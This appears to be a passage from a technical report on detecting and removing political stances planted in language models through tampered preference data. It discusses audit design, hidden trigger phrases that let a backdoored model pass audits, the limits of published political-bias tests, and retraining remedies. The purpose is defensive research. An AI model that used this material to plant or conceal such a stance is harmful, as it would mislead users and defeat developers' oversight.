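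Audit questions need to use several names for the same subject, because tampering in Baumgärtner and colleagues' reward models had a weaker average effect on subjects similar to the target than on the target itself. An audit with questions only about "migrants" could therefore understate the effect of an attack that used the word "refugees". A large gap between the results for the two words is also a reason to suspect tampering.

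Tracing a shift to particular pairs is difficult even with access to the tampered model. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several standard methods for finding tampered pairs, using models trained on data in which 5 percent of the pairs had been tampered with. Neither the models' internal representations nor their gradients separated tampered pairs from clean ones. The groups made up mostly of tampered pairs contained only one to five pairs each. Removing the tenth of the data that the model fitted best eliminated 60 percent of the flipped pairs chosen by DPO score, but this method worked poorly when the flipped pairs were chosen at random.

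Retraining without one source at a time is slower but gives a clearer answer. If only one of 16 sources caused the shift, a developer could instead find it in four training runs by leaving out half of the remaining candidates each time. This requires a record of each pair's source.

A hidden trigger phrase can defeat the audit, because without it the model may answer questions about immigration just as a model trained on clean data does. Asking more questions won't help unless one of them includes the trigger. The developer has a better chance of finding the phrase in the training data, where it has to appear repeatedly and a word-frequency filter like the one Draganov and colleagues tested may catch it.

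### Political tests that developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both published automated political-bias tests in late 2025. Fortune (2025) linked the industry's interest in political bias to the Trump administration's new procurement rules and the business risk of bias complaints.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The five prompts on each topic range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving personal opinions, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found about 30 percent less bias in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o and o3. The models were less neutral in response to strongly worded liberal prompts than to strongly worded conservative ones.

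Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a model helps both sides equally well, using 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides on 150 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, xAI's Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89, and Meta's Llama 4 66. Anthropic had reported some assessment of political bias for each of its models since February 2025, and it released the new test for others to use.

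Both companies' headline scores are averages, so they are poor at detecting an attack on one issue. If Anthropic's topics have equal numbers of prompts, a model that went from perfect to zero on one topic would lose only 0.7 points overall, less than the gap between the two Claude models. In OpenAI's test, the same failure would add at most 0.01 to a score that runs from 0 to 1. Scoring each topic separately and comparing successive versions of a model would make either test a reasonable audit. Anthropic's release lets outsiders do this for any model they can query.

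A model could still pass Anthropic's main measure after its stance had moved. When asked, it might write equally good essays for and against admitting refugees, yet argue for one side when a user asks a neutral question. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic also found that system prompts can noticeably change the scores, so an audit for tampering should give both models the same system prompt, or none.

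### Training the stance out again

Sanderson and colleagues provide the closest evidence on whether clean training removes tampered behaviour. In their experiments, clean DPO or PPO mostly removed backdoors planted during supervised fine-tuning, but backdoors planted during DPO survived into PPO. No published study appears to have planted a political stance through preference data and then tried to remove it with further training.

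The two-answer formula suggests that retraining on honest labels undoes more of the damage when it starts from the model as it was before preference training than when it starts from the tampered model. Suppose a developer takes the tampered refugee model as the new reference model and trains it on the 400 honest labels, with β at 0.1. If 62 flips had brought the model to 50 percent B, retraining lowers that to about 2 percent. If 100 flips had brought it to 98 percent, the retrained model still gives B nearly half the time. Training the earlier model on the same honest labels results in 0.2 percent B in both cases.

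Under the formula, clean data on other subjects wouldn't change the stance, though it might have some effect in a real model. A developer who finds a planted stance therefore needs honest pairs on that issue, and restarting from an earlier copy of the model works better than continuing to train the tampered one.
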